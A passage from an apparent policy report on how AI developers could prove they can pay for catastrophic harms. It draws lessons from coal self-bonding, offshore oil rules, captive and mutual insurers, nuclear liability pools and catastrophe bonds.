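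The clean-up obligations survived the companies' bankruptcies because the mines could still produce coal, which gave creditors a reason to keep them open and to pay for new bonds. A defender of self-bonding could cite this as evidence that the system worked, but an AI developer that had just caused a catastrophe might have no customers and no permission to operate. Its victims would also need the money immediately, whereas most of the reclamation could wait until mining ended.

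GAO recommended that Congress abolish self-bonding for coal mines, and the Interior Department neither agreed nor disagreed. Virginia had already stopped accepting self-bonds, and Wyoming was considering stricter criteria. The Wyoming Environmental Quality Council's *Statement of Principal Reasons for Adoption* (2019) explained the revised rules that followed.

### One balance sheet, many promises

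A company can also pass a financial test by showing the same assets to several regulators. The company in the earlier example had a net worth of $1 billion and could self-bond $250 million. If eight states each applied the 25% limit without knowing about the others, it could self-bond $2 billion, twice its net worth. GAO found that states generally looked at a company's activity within their own borders, so a state might not know about the company's self-bonds elsewhere.

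The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has the same problem with hazardous waste facilities and Superfund sites, which are contaminated places in a federal clean-up programme. It lets companies guarantee their own clean-up costs if they pass one of two tests, one based on the company's assets and liabilities and the other on its assets and bond rating. A parent or another affiliated company can give the guarantee instead if it passes. The main evidence is a letter from the company's chief financial officer, supported by an accountant's report, which regulators review once a year.

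The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Self-Insurance for Companies With Multiple Cleanup Liabilities Presents Financial and Environmental Risks* (2017) found that when the agency reviewed one of a company's self-insured liabilities, it did not check all the others. In February 2017 the EPA estimated that 17 companies or other responsible parties were using their own finances to guarantee a total of 53 Superfund sites, with each guaranteeing more than one. It could not make a similar estimate for hazardous waste facilities because its data systems could not track a company's liabilities across programmes.

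Staff in one EPA region told the inspectors that a company could pass the test by reporting only its liabilities in that region, even if its total liabilities would have made it fail. The agency's guidance did not require staff to check with other regions. In a survey, 19 of the 27 staff who answered said that a lack of training and expertise was a moderate or extreme obstacle to reviewing financial assurance.

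The inspectors counted almost $3 billion of expired, missing or insufficient assurance of all kinds in the EPA's records. This figure is unreliable because the agency said some of the gaps came from data entry errors. One region's list is better documented. It showed 12 facilities without valid assurance in October 2015, with a total shortfall of about $78.2 million. Seven had still not complied in December 2017.

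The same thing could happen with AI. If regulators in four countries each required $20 billion, a developer could show the same $80 billion balance sheet to all of them, and a single global catastrophe could trigger all four claims at once. Regulators could share a register of these promises fairly cheaply. Credit raters would also have some advantage, because they normally look at the debts of a whole corporate group, but they would still have to decide how to treat a liability that does not exist until something goes wrong.

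### When a third party made the promise

Most coal companies buy surety bonds instead. In 2017, regulators held $10.2 billion of assurance for coal mines, $7.8 billion of it in surety bonds. When an operator abandons a mine, the regulator may let the surety do the reclamation instead of paying. *Reclamation Bonds* (Early and Gorton, 2022) describes the surety's work, which includes monitoring the operator's performance after the bond is sold.

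Regulators collected on more than 450 assurances between July 2007 and June 2016. The money covered the cost of reclaiming the mine in about 52% of cases and fell short in about 22%. Regulators did not yet know the outcome in the other 26%; excluding those, the money fell short in about 30% of cases. The figures combine surety bonds with collateral and do not measure how often a surety failed to pay. State officials attributed some of the shortfalls to unexpected water pollution and to companies that had not followed their mining plans. A regulator could therefore run out of money even when a solvent guarantor paid in full.

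The water pollution problem comes partly from the law. Regulators cannot legally approve a mine they expect to cause long-term water pollution, so the original assurance never includes the cost of treating it. If the pollution appears anyway, the regulator must ask for more money late in the mine's life, when the operator may not have it. An AI law could easily repeat this mistake. If regulators allowed only models they judged safe, and based the required assurance on that judgment, the assurance would be smallest for the disasters they had failed to foresee.

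Some sureties did fail. In Alabama, a surety that had guaranteed $760,000 for four mines became insolvent, and by May 2017 the state had collected only $127,000. In Alaska, the state had collected nothing on a $150,000 bond because the surety had gone bankrupt. These sums are tiny compared with $7.8 billion, and GAO, in earlier work on environmental clean-up, judged the risk of surety bonds low to moderate and the risk of self-bonds relatively high. But the failures show that a state licence, which federal rules require sureties to hold, does not guarantee payment.

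When self-bonded companies switch to surety bonds, some of the risk moves from the public to the sureties. But if only a few sureties take it on, a regulator could replace dozens of weak promises with two or three that would fail together. A surety that specialises in coal would face claims from many mines in the same slump, unlike one that also guarantees roads, schools and customs duties.

The US Treasury publishes a list of approved sureties, which coal regulators can also use. A surety on the list generally may not carry more than a tenth of its capital and surplus on one federal bond unless it passes on the excess, for example to a reinsurer. Under the same limit, an insurer with $2 billion of capital could keep only $200 million of an AI developer's risk, so it could not take on alone the $5 billion policy that AM Best's capital ratio might miss. Nobody would need to estimate the chance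 of a catastrophe to apply the limit. Guaranteeing the illustrative $20 billion would take sureties with $200 billion of capital between them, close to a fifth of the surplus of all American property and casualty insurers. The limit would not stop a surety from selling many small guarantees exposed to the same AI failure.

#### Would strong companies miss self-bonding?

In 2001, the federal Bureau of Land Management ended self-bonding for mines that produce metals such as gold and copper. It rejected the usual defence, that self-bonding saves sound companies the cost of a guarantee they don't need, and reasoned that a company strong enough to self-bond should have little trouble getting another kind of assurance. *Now is the time to end self bonding*, a report by WORC, a campaign group in the western states, adds that self-bonds don't give regulators readily accessible money if a company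 abandons a mine, and argues that coal companies and sureties could both cope with a ban.

This argument is persuasive for coal. Sureties charge strong companies little, so self-bonding saves those companies little and most benefits the ones that sureties distrust. The argument is weaker for AI, because even a very strong developer could not buy $20 billion of cover today. A legislator might have to accept some self-bonding at first, but could require the developer to pay cash into a trust each year while it was still financially healthy.

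### A credit rating in place of a bond

Offshore oil companies must remove their platforms and plug their wells when production ends. In *Offshore Oil and Gas Resources*, a 2015 report, the US Government Accountability Office found that bonds and other financial assurance covered less than 8% of the estimated $38.2 billion cost of this work, mainly because the government had waived the requirement for companies it considered financially strong. More than 30 offshore companies have gone bankrupt since 2009.

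The government responded by using credit ratings. In April 2024, the Interior Department's Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) issued a rule that excuses a company from extra assurance if it has an investment-grade rating (BBB- or better from S&P). A company without a rating can ask BOEM to work one out from its audited accounts. A weaker company can still avoid the requirement if the oil and gas left in its lease is worth at least three times the clean-up cost. Interior Department officials reasoned that after a bankruptcy, another company would want to take over such a lease and its obligations.

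The Dodd-Frank Act required agencies to remove credit ratings from federal rules on the creditworthiness of securities, but BOEM's rule concerns companies. BOEM preferred ratings to its earlier net worth test because rating agencies also consider cash flow and business outlook, so they may notice trouble before it appears on a balance sheet. The coal bankruptcies support this reasoning.

The rule has had little effect so far. Several states and industry associations sued before it came into force, and in April 2025 a court paused the case so that the new administration could reconsider the rule. In March 2026, BOEM proposed to loosen it in *Risk Management and Financial Assurance for OCS Lease and Grant Obligations* (2026), and acknowledged that it had not yet required companies to provide the assurance. BOEM stopped taking comments on May 15 and had not published a final rule by July, when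 the Interior Department merged BOEM with the bureau that estimates clean-up costs. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that Democrats and environmentalists complained that the merger undid reforms made after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster.

| | 2024 rule | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest rating that excuses a company | BBB- | BB- |
| Can a previous owner's rating excuse it? | No | Yes |
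| Chance that the required sum covers the clean-up | 70% | 50% |
| Total extra assurance | $7.0 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Yearly cost to companies | $567 million | $59 million |

#### The case for BB-

BOEM defends the lower threshold with S&P's default records. On average, 0.21% of companies rated BBB- defaulted within a year, compared with 0.87% of those rated BB-. The companies between the two thresholds have about $327 million of clean-up liabilities. Multiplying each group's liabilities by its default rate gives an expected cost of about $1.6 million a year, while the companies would save $13.7 million a year in premiums.

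The calculation is reasonable for one year, but platforms last for decades. At a constant 0.87% a year, a company would have a 12% chance of defaulting within 15 years, compared with 3% at 0.21%. BOEM replies that it reviews companies at least once a year and can demand assurance at any sign of trouble. Wyoming had the same power over Alpha but used it too late. BOEM's best evidence is that it found only two BB-rated oil and gas companies that went bankrupt within a year of losing that rating, and both kept their clean-up obligations, but two companies are a small sample.

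The proposal also keeps the rule that when S&P's and Moody's ratings differ, the higher one counts, which encourages rating shopping. State rules on reinsurance collateral use the lowest rating instead.

#### Previous owners as guarantors

Most of the reduction comes from counting previous owners of a lease, and only a small part comes from the lower rating threshold. Previous owners remain liable for wells and platforms that existed when they sold the lease, so if a small company fails, the government can order the major oil company that built the platform to remove it. BOEM compares these previous owners to sureties and argues that a bond mainly protects them, not taxpayers. It also says that the government's recent losses have come from properties with no previous owner to call on.

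That is fair evidence for the policy. But under the proposal a previous owner would need only a BB- rating, and a long fall in oil prices could ruin both companies. BOEM might then be unable to collect from either.

#### Why a developer's own rating would be worth less

Oil companies must remove their platforms whether or not they go bankrupt, and the bill for one platform rarely ruins them. Their ordinary default rate is therefore a rough guide to whether they will be able to pay. An AI developer would owe nothing in most years, and then might owe enough to make it insolvent. If a developer rated BBB- had a 0.21% chance of defaulting each year, BOEM's method would put the expected cost of leaving $20 billion unsecured at $42 million a year. That estimate would be of little use if the developer could not pay damages that large, however unlikely it was to miss an ordinary debt payment.

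### Do companies behave better when somebody else is liable?

BOEM counts premiums as a burden and weighs them only against the risk of default. It does not estimate whether companies that must buy bonds cause less damage. The economist Judson Boomhower studied that question among Texas oil and gas producers in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019).

In the early 2000s Texas began requiring all operators to post a bond or similar assurance before renewing their yearly licences. A single bond for all of an operator's wells had to be between $25,000 and $250,000, depending on the number of wells. Because companies renewed their licences in different months, Boomhower could compare those that already had to comply with those that did not yet, which helps separate the effect of the bonds from that of oil price changes.

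About 6% of producers left the market immediately. They were mostly small and more likely than others to have poor environmental records. The smallest 80% of those that stayed cut their oil production by about 4% on average. Environmental outcomes, including those related to groundwater contamination, improved sharply. Large companies, which already had plenty to lose, changed much less.

This fits Shavell's theory of judgment-proof companies, including his warning that such requirements can push out companies with few assets. In Texas that tradeoff was probably worthwhile, because the companies that left tended to be the more damaging ones.

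The effect on AI developers is harder to predict. A surety in Texas knew that every well would eventually need plugging and roughly what that would cost, and it could look up an operator's past violations. It had good reason to refuse careless operators or demand collateral from them. A surety for an AI developer would have much less information and might charge careful and careless developers the same. The developer would then have little to gain from being careful, unless the surety could recover its payout from the developer afterwards or held some of the developer's assets as collateral.

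## Would a captive or mutual insurer survive the loss it covers?

A developer that no surety will guarantee could set up its own insurer, known as a captive. Companies with landfills and hazardous waste sites did this when commercial insurers wanted both a premium and collateral equal to the whole future clean-up bill. State environmental regulators then had to decide whether a policy from a company's own subsidiary was worth anything.

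EPA sought advice from its Environmental Financial Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, which held a workshop on captives in New York in June 2006. The board's work is the nearest precedent for using private raters to certify AI assurance, because it considered whether regulators should accept captives and whether the law should require a minimum rating.

### The money behind a captive

The Environmental Financial Advisory Board's *Captive Insurance as a Financial Assurance Tool* (2006) summarizes a workshop at which Derick White explained the capital requirements for captives in Vermont. White was the state's director of captive insurance, and Vermont had licensed over half of the captives in the United States. He said the legal minimum was $250,000, which was rarely enough. A captive that insured clean-up costs generally needed capital equal to a third of its obligations, though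 Vermont might accept a quarter if the parent was strong and ask for half or more if it was weak. The parent could provide a letter of credit instead of cash, as long as it came from an approved bank and the state could draw on it.

At the usual ratio, a captive that guaranteed the illustrative $20 billion would need about $6.7 billion. The other $13.3 billion would have to come from investment income, later premiums or the parent. That may be reasonable for a landfill that will close in 20 years, because the captive has time to build up its funds, but an AI catastrophe could happen in the captive's first year.

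A captive's capital is also less secure if it is invested in the parent company. Richard Swanson, who chaired a working group of state waste officials, told the workshop that about half of the money Vermont's captives reinvested went back to their parents, through commercial paper and stock. Suppose an AI developer's captive lent half of its $6.7 billion to the developer, which then failed. The captive would have about $3.3 billion left, a sixth of what it had promised, and an unsecured claim on a bankrupt company. Shares in the developer would be worth even less, because creditors must be paid in full before shareholders get anything. A promise by the developer to top up the captive is effectively a self-bond, because it depends on the developer's own ability to pay.

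Vermont had to approve in advance each loan a captive made to its parent, and the parent needed an investment-grade rating and a tangible net worth of at least $100 million. If the parent lost that rating, Vermont asked for some of the money back or stopped further lending. This could work for a company in slow decline, but a developer that had just caused a catastrophe would be unlikely to repay its captive on request.

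A captive that was really separate from its parent would hold its paid-in capital in unrelated assets, lend the parent nothing, and buy reinsurance from outside companies that would have to pay even if the parent went bankrupt. The reinsurance is the hardest part to get. Only one of the ten Vermont captives that insured clean-up costs had any. Rodney Taylor, an insurance consultant, told the workshop that few reinsurers employed environmental specialists and that reinsurers preferred large, experienced insurers. Taylor also thought captives were best at covering small, frequent losses, whereas environmental claims tend to be large and rare. Captives would be even less suited to covering AI catastrophes than environmental claims.

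Another option is fronting, in which an independent insurer issues the policy and the captive reinsures it. Victims can then claim from the independent insurer even if the captive fails. But that insurer then bears the risk of the captive's insolvency, and Taylor said insurers were reluctant to front environmental policies because they assumed the captive would fail.

Some captives have stayed solvent when their parents went bankrupt. White knew of fewer than five that had needed state-supervised rehabilitation when the parent went bankrupt, and in most of those cases the parent recovered. Another speaker pointed out that Texaco's captive, Heddington, stayed solvent while Texaco was in bankruptcy. This is good evidence that insurance law can protect a captive's money from its parent's creditors. It is weaker evidence about wrong-way risk, because Texaco went bankrupt over a court judgment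 about a takeover, not an accident of the kind captives insure.

### What EPA's advisers recommended

Thirteen states refused to accept captives as environmental assurance. They mainly objected that a captive and the company it guaranteed could fail together. They also worried about captives licensed in places with weaker rules than Vermont's, and about who would control the money. Keith Kihara, a California regulator, noted that Vermont would decide whether to release a captive's letters of credit, even if California needed the money quickly to stop pollution.

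AM Best's analysts replied that they used the same financial model for captives as for other insurers, and that a given grade meant the same for both. They assessed the captive alone, then considered its parent, including whether the parent had promised to provide more capital. If the parent was in trouble, they would lower the captive's rating even if the captive was still strong. Keith Powell, who reviewed financial assurance for Nebraska, thought this confirmed the states' objection, since a rating that depends on the parent's health shows that the parent has not transferred the risk. AM Best was right to consider the parent, but Powell has a good point, because a regulator looking for an independent guarantor would get a grade that partly reflected the parent's finances.

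The board reported in March 2007. The Environmental Financial Advisory Board's *EFAB Report on the Use of Captive Insurance as Financial Assurance Tool* (2007) recommended that EPA accept a captive's policy if any one of three conditions held:

- the parent, or another financially responsible affiliate, passed EPA's financial test and guaranteed the captive's obligations unconditionally
- that affiliate had an investment-grade credit rating
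- AM Best or a comparable agency rated the captive "secure", which on AM Best's scale means B+ or better.

The agency would have to review the captive's rating at least once a year, and states would have to be notified of any change within 30 days. The board also concluded that a respected rating agency was in the best position to decide how much capital each captive needed. In effect, a private company would have set the standard and checked whether captives met it. The board's main reason was that states had few people who could analyse an insurer's credit.

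The second condition did not require the captive to be financially independent of its parent, and a parent's investment-grade rating is weak evidence that its captive can pay after the parent fails. B+ was also a low minimum for clean-up obligations that could last for decades. In AM Best's figures for 1977 to 2009, 14.7% of insurers rated B++ or B+ became impaired within 15 years.

The board had some interest in the outcome. White mentioned at the workshop that nine of its members were affiliated with companies that had captives in Vermont, and the treasurer of Waste Management, a large landfill company, had led the effort to organise the event. AM Best also stood to gain customers from a rating requirement. These interests don't make the recommendation wrong, and the board did hear from its critics, but an AI regulator should expect advice from the same people.

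#### EPA's long delay

EPA had promised to decide, within a year of receiving the board's advice and finishing its own study of insurance, whether to write new rules. EPA's *Response to Recommendation 4.1* listed a minimum rating and fronting among the options for captives. In April 2007 the agency took the board's recommendations "under advisement".

Nine years later, the federal rules for insurers of hazardous waste sites were still those of 1982. An insurer, captive or not, needed a state licence or permission to sell specialist cover, but no minimum rating. EPA's *Potential Issuer Eligibility Requirements for Insurance, Surety Bonds, Letters of Credit* (2016) considered captives again, for a planned rule on metal mines and similar operations. EPA did not expect to accept them, because it was still concerned that they were too closely tied to the companies they insured. It planned to ask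 for comments on whether to require a minimum rating instead, or to accept only captives with several owners.

Some of the paper's evidence was weak. It cited the collapse of Reliance in 2001 as an example of a captive failing with its parent, but Reliance's insurers sold cover to the public. The paper reported that in 2004 the average single-parent captive in Bermuda passed on 24% of its premiums to reinsurers, compared with 40% for commercial insurers. EPA suggested that companies might take fewer risks when their own subsidiary insured them. But less reinsurance also means that more of the risk stayed with the parent, which the states had objected to.

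In the paper, EPA looked up 25 randomly chosen insurers from its hazardous waste programme and found that seven had no rating from AM Best, Moody's or S&P. A minimum rating requirement would have excluded those seven unless they obtained one. EPA also traced the earlier ratings of 118 property and casualty insurers that failed between 2001 and 2010. Three years before failing, 85 had a "secure" rating from AM Best. One year before, 34 still did, and in the year of failure only one did. Yearly reviews would therefore have caught most of these insurers, but that would have helped only if the regulator could replace the guarantee within a few months.

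In December 2017 EPA decided not to issue the mining rule, which left the question about captives open.

In 2000 Nebraska began to require that a captive have an AM Best rating and at least $100 million of capital and surplus, and that its parent pass the financial test. One company switched to surety bonds and another used the financial test alone, so Nebraska had no captives left. California's toxic substances agency later argued that a parent strong enough to pass the test would not need a captive. An AI developer's captive, too, would add protection only if it had money that would still be there when the parent's was gone. In 2012 California's landfill programme compromised by temporarily letting captives provide up to half of an owner's assurance. Under that limit, a developer's captive could provide $10 billion of the $20 billion.

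### A mutual owned by AI developers

Trout would bar pure captives but encourage a mutual of frontier developers. Trout and colleagues want commercial insurers and reinsurers to contribute expertise to the mutual, but do not expect them to supply most of the money. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist add that the mutual would enforce safety standards, review its members' incidents and pool their safety research.

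The model for an AI mutual is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which American nuclear operators own. Trout (2024) explains in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that NEIL's members must also join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants. When one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the federal nuclear regulator, and the company's two top executives lost their jobs. A mutual with that much influence over AI developers might prevent some disasters, which capital alone cannot do.

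NEIL is a less exact model for a guarantor, though, because it mainly covers its members' own damaged plants and lost output. An AI mutual would have to pay claims by the public. American Nuclear Insurers covers claims of that kind, but it is not a mutual.

Rating agencies have graded NEIL in the A range, along with Oil Insurance Limited, a Bermuda mutual that covers oil and energy companies. Both can raise money from their members after a bad year. The oil mutual recovers large losses through higher premiums over the next few years. NEIL can call for extra premiums, and can demand collateral from a member whose credit rating falls below investment grade. High ratings make sense for mutuals like these because when one member has an accident, the others can usually still pay. After a refinery fire, for example, other oil companies can still sell petrol, and the price may rise.

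An AI mutual could not count on that, and because it would be new, it would have only financial projections to show a rater. AM Best's analysts told the 2006 workshop that they normally wanted three to five years of operating experience before rating a captive, or four to seven years of projections if it had less.

### What if two of five members default?

Suppose five developers set up a mutual insurer that promises to pay up to $20 billion. Together they pay in $2 billion and agree to supply the other $18 billion in equal shares of $3.6 billion if the mutual calls for it. An AI disaster then leads to claims for the full $20 billion, and two members default. The other three pay $10.8 billion. With the $2 billion already paid in, the mutual has $12.8 billion, and victims get 64% of what it owes them.

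If *n* members promise a total of *L*, pay in *P* and owe the rest in equal shares, and *d* of them default, the mutual has

*P* + (1 − *d*/*n*)(*L* − *P*).

The table applies this to five members and a $20 billion promise.

| Members that default | Available with $2 billion paid in | Available with $10 billion paid in |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| One | $16.4 billion | $18 billion |
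| Two | $12.8 billion | $16 billion |
| Three | $9.2 billion | $14 billion |

The member that caused the disaster is the most likely to default, since it may also face claims above the mutual's limit. If only that member defaulted, the mutual with $2 billion paid in would be $3.6 billion short. It would need $15 billion paid in, three-quarters of the total promised, to be sure of having $18 billion after two defaults.

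Whether a financial strength rating would reveal this depends on how the rating committee treated the $18 billion members had promised. If the committee ignored it, the mutual would have $2 billion of capital behind a $20 billion policy, and a test that assumed a full claim would rule out a high rating. If the committee counted all of it, the mutual would look fully funded. AM Best's model includes a charge for credit risk, so a committee might count part of each promise, depending on the member's credit rating.

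This could badly understate the risk. If S&P rated all five developers BBB-, each would have a 0.21% chance of defaulting within a year, by BOEM's figures. If their defaults were independent, two or more would default in the same year only about once in 23,000 years, and the expected loss on the $18 billion would be about $38 million. But the mutual would call for the money only after a disaster. If each member then had a 40% chance of defaulting, the expected loss would be $7.2 billion, about 190 times as much.

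Trout and colleagues describe how a catastrophic failure could weaken developers that had no part in it. The failure could destroy investors' confidence in AI, leading to share sell-offs, tighter credit and a regulatory clampdown. They add that disappointing profits could have a similar effect.

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026 without any catastrophe. An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., December 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). If the mutual had invested its $2 billion in that index, it would have lost $500 million before receiving any claims. The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" (Reuters, November 2026, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). When AI companies fund one another in this way, one member's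 financial trouble can quickly spread to the others.

But falling share prices alone do not make a company default, and the richest developers could easily afford a $3.6 billion call. Microsoft and Alphabet have long had some of the highest credit ratings of any companies. The call would be less than 3% of the $131 billion Anthropic had when it filed its prospectus. A mutual of the five richest developers could probably keep a $20 billion promise even after a severe market fall.

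The mutual would be weaker if its members included start-ups that depend on new investment, and some of these may have no public credit rating for a committee to use. Rich members may not stay rich either. Anthropic, for example, has committed to spend several times its cash on computing power. A $200 billion promise would also be much harder to keep, because if the members had still paid in only $2 billion in total, each would owe $39.6 billion.

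A collateral rule like NEIL's would help if a member weakened slowly. After a disaster, it could make matters worse by requiring cash from several struggling members at once, much as AIG's contracts required cash from AIG in 2008.

### How nuclear operators prove they can pay

American nuclear operators also rely on money they would raise only after an accident. Trout and colleagues describe three layers of cover under the Price-Anderson Act. Commercial insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage, the nuclear industry covers about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the third layer. The industry's layer has grown with inflation. Since an adjustment in 2023, an operator can owe up to about $166 million per reactor for one accident, or nearly $16 billion across the country's 95 or so reactors.

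Operators would pay the $166 million in yearly instalments of no more than about $25 million per reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes each operator prove every year that it could pay. It accepts a surety bond, a letter of credit, a loan facility, government securities in escrow, or certified accounts that show enough cash or cash flow. The proof has to cover only one year's instalment, not the full amount.

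If the owners of two reactors defaulted, the nuclear industry's layer would lose about 2% of its money, whereas two defaults in the AI example would remove 40% of the callable money. The nuclear layer is less diversified than it looks, because some companies own many reactors. It also has wrong-way risk, meaning that an accident can weaken the companies that must pay for it. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, for example, Japan shut down all its reactors for a time. But many nuclear operators also have other power stations, and their customers still need electricity, so they may still have income after an accident.

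Paying in instalments makes default less likely. If each member of the AI mutual could spread its $3.6 billion over seven years, it would owe about $514 million a year, which a weakened developer might be able to pay. Victims would have to wait, though, unless a bank or the government advanced the money.

An AI law could instead require proof that the whole call would be paid. If each member gave the mutual a $3.6 billion letter of credit, the banks would pay even if two members defaulted. At an illustrative fee of 1%, this would cost each member $36 million a year. The banks would have to survive the same disaster, but a rater has far more evidence about large banks than about a new AI mutual.

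Trout also wants to copy the nuclear liability rules. Victims would not need to prove that the developer was at fault, they could claim only from the developer, and the law would cap what the developer owed. With a cap, the mutual would know the most it could have to pay. If only the developer were liable, commercial insurers would not have to pay for the same disaster through several customers' policies, but victims would depend more on the mutual.

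### Making the other developers pay the shortfall

Legislators could also make the rest of the industry liable for any catastrophic damage the responsible developer cannot pay for, as Friedman (2025) proposes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*. Each of the other developers would pay a share based on its own riskiness, which a formula would estimate from measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. Developers would then have a reason to watch one another and share safety tools.

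Suppose this rule also covered members' defaults in the example. The three solvent developers would owe the missing $7.2 billion, split equally. Each one's bill would rise from $3.6 billion to $6 billion, and victims would get the full $20 billion. But if the larger bill made a third developer default, the last two would owe $9 billion each. The rule would therefore raise more money as long as the remaining developers were strong enough to pay, but it could ruin any that were already weak.

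Friedman's model is the state guaranty association, through which insurers help pay the claims of an insolvent competitor. These associations have a much easier job than a handful of AI developers would have in covering an enormous loss, because many insurers share the cost and the law limits what each claimant can get. EPA notes that Nevada's association generally pays no more than $300,000 and Vermont's no more than $500,000.

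The formula could also charge the most to developers that could not pay. A start-up that trained huge models on rented computers might be rated very risky but have little money. Basing the shares on wealth would raise more money but give developers less reason to be careful.

Sharing the cost could encourage recklessness, since a developer might expect its competitors to pay for its mistakes. Friedman replies that developers already leave the public to pay for losses they can't afford, and that competitors are better placed than the public to object. The simplest safeguard would be to make the others pay only after the responsible developer had run out of money. But that could destroy a company whose safety research was valuable, so Friedman also considers having the others pay sooner and the responsible developer repay them over time. Victims would then not have to wait for a bankruptcy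 court to establish how much the developer had left.

Friedman suggests that developers could form mutuals to insure themselves against this shared liability. A mutual would spread the cost of an ordinary failure, but it would not add money after a disaster that weakened all its members, because it would be collecting from the same developers whose defaults it was meant to cover.

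## Do catastrophe bonds and escrowed funds make a solvency rating unnecessary?

A mutual that has to collect $18 billion from its members after a disaster can pay victims only if the members still have the money. A catastrophe bond collects the money from investors beforehand. Insurers developed these bonds after Hurricane Andrew, which caused $15.5 billion of insured losses in 1992 and led eight insurance companies to fail, according to the Chicago Fed's *Catastrophe Bonds* (2018). They sold the first ones in 1997. Risk & Insurance's *CAT Bond Issuance Hits Record High As Reinsurance Capital Floods Market* reports that the main part of the market had grown to about $64 billion by mid-2026.

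### Where the money goes

In November 2010 the insurer American Family Mutual bought protection against losses from thunderstorms and tornadoes from Mariah Re, a company whose only business was a single catastrophe bond. Investors paid $100 million for the bond, and Mariah Re put the cash into a fund that held US Treasury securities. American Family paid Mariah Re $6.25 million a year. Mariah Re passed this on to the investors as a 6.25% coupon, along with whatever the fund earned.

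If the next three years were quiet, investors would get their $100 million back. If the whole insurance industry's losses from such storms, *L*, went above $825 million, American Family would get a dollar for every dollar of the excess, up to $100 million:

payout = the smaller of $100 million and (*L* − $825 million).

The tornadoes of 2011 were the costliest on record in the United States. By the end of October, AIR Worldwide, the modelling firm responsible for estimating *L*, had put it at $836.6 million, which meant investors would lose $11.6 million. Four weeks later, AIR changed its label for a storm in Kansas from "non-metro" to "metro". That raised the estimate to $954.6 million, and investors lost the whole $100 million.

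American Family did not have to worry whether a guarantor could pay, because the money was already in the account. A bond like this can pay out even if the disaster ruins its sponsor. The Californian utility PG&E sponsored a $200 million bond against wildfires that its equipment might cause. The Camp Fire destroyed the town of Paradise in November 2018, and PG&E filed for bankruptcy two months later. Artemis, a news service that covers catastrophe bonds, lists the bond as a total loss for investors, paid out in 2020. This is the closest precedent for an AI developer's bond, although $200 million was a tiny part of what PG&E owed.

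The bond still depends on its sponsor. The special company pays the sponsor, not the people the sponsor has harmed, so if a developer were bankrupt when its $20 billion arrived, other creditors might claim a share. To prevent that, the contract would have to send the money to a trust for the victims. The sponsor must also keep paying the coupon, because if it stops, investors can usually take their money back and the cover ends. A regulator could require developers to pay the coupons in advance, but at 10% a year, three years of coupons on a $20 billion bond would cost $6 billion.

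### What a rating of the bond measures

Full collateral removes most of the doubt about the guarantor's ability to pay, but someone still has to estimate the expected loss, choose safe collateral, and write and apply the trigger.

| Judgment | Who usually makes it | What a rating agency adds |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | An outside modelling firm | Stress tests of the firm's results |
| Safety of the collateral | The bankers and lawyers who set up the special company | Minimum standards for the fund or bank that holds the money |
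| Trigger | The sponsor writes it, and a modelling firm or claims auditor may apply it | An opinion on how likely it is to cost investors money |

According to S&P Global Ratings' *Credit FAQ* (2023), the agency normally gives a catastrophe bond the lowest of three grades, which reflect the sponsor's credit, the chance that the trigger will release money, and the credit quality of the collateral. Because a sudden disaster can wipe out a bond overnight, S&P usually rates a bond that one event can trigger no higher than bb+, just below investment grade. The rating can reach bbb+ if the yearly chance of the bond being triggered is 0.2% or less. Moody's starts from the modelled expected loss and then considers collateral, counterparties and legal risk, according to Artemis.

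Catastrophe bond ratings are for investors, who lose money when victims get paid. A bond with a trigger that no disaster could meet would be ideal for investors, but it would never pay victims. A law that required an A rating from S&P would rule out nearly every bond that a single AI catastrophe could trigger, and a law that preferred higher ratings would favour the bonds least likely to pay victims.

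The collateral analysis is the part of the rating that would help a regulator, but its result can't be read from the final grade. A bond rated BB because of hurricane risk might be backed by Treasury bills or by much worse assets.

### When the models change

S&P relies on models from outside firms that it considers credible and is unlikely to rate a catastrophe bond that uses the sponsor's own model. It stress-tests the results and can move the grade for event risk by up to two notches.

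In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, the three main modelling firms revised their estimates of hurricane losses. Claims Journal (2006) reported that S&P responded by changing its criteria and putting several existing bonds on watch for a downgrade. An agency would have no established models of AI catastrophes to rely on, so it might reasonably refuse to rate the bond.

Victims have less reason to care whether the model estimates the chance of a catastrophe correctly if the bond is fully collateralised, because the money is there whatever the chance was. If the model is wrong, investors have charged too little or the developer has paid too much. With an insurer, victims have more reason to care, because a small error in the estimated chance of a claim could change the insurer's rating.

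### Collateral that was not there

Before 2008, the special company often held riskier assets than Treasury securities, and an investment bank promised to cover any fall in the assets' value through a total return swap. Lehman Brothers had made that promise for four bonds when it failed in September 2008.

Insurance Times reported that the collateral for at least some of the bonds was understood to include mortgage-related collateralised debt obligations. An investor who bought one of the bonds second-hand had no way to find out what its collateral included. The table combines the sizes and S&P ratings in Artemis' *Lehman Brothers related catastrophe bonds on credit watch* with the losses Artemis later recorded.

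| Bond | Sponsor | Size | Rating before Lehman failed | Investors' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ajax Re | Aspen | $100 million | BB | $72 million |
| Carillon | Munich Re | $84.5 million | BB- | $31 million |
| Newton Re | Catlin | $150 million | BB | $4 million |
| Willow Re | Allstate | $250 million | BB+ | $10 million |

Investors lost $117 million, about a fifth of the total, even though no storm or earthquake had triggered any of the bonds. Ajax and Newton had the same rating, but holders of Ajax lost 72% of their money and holders of Newton lost less than 3%. The difference came from the collateral, which the ratings did not reflect.

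AM Best cut three of the bonds to "c" in October 2008, after Lehman had gone bankrupt. It doubted that anyone would replace Lehman and could not tell what the collateral was worth (Insurance Journal, 2008). Ajax failed to repay its investors in full when it matured, and S&P lowered it to D (Artemis). In January 2011, some holders of Newton accepted the collateral instead of cash, which AM Best counted as a default (Artemis, *Lehman linked catastrophe bond Newton Re Ltd. defaults on final payment*).

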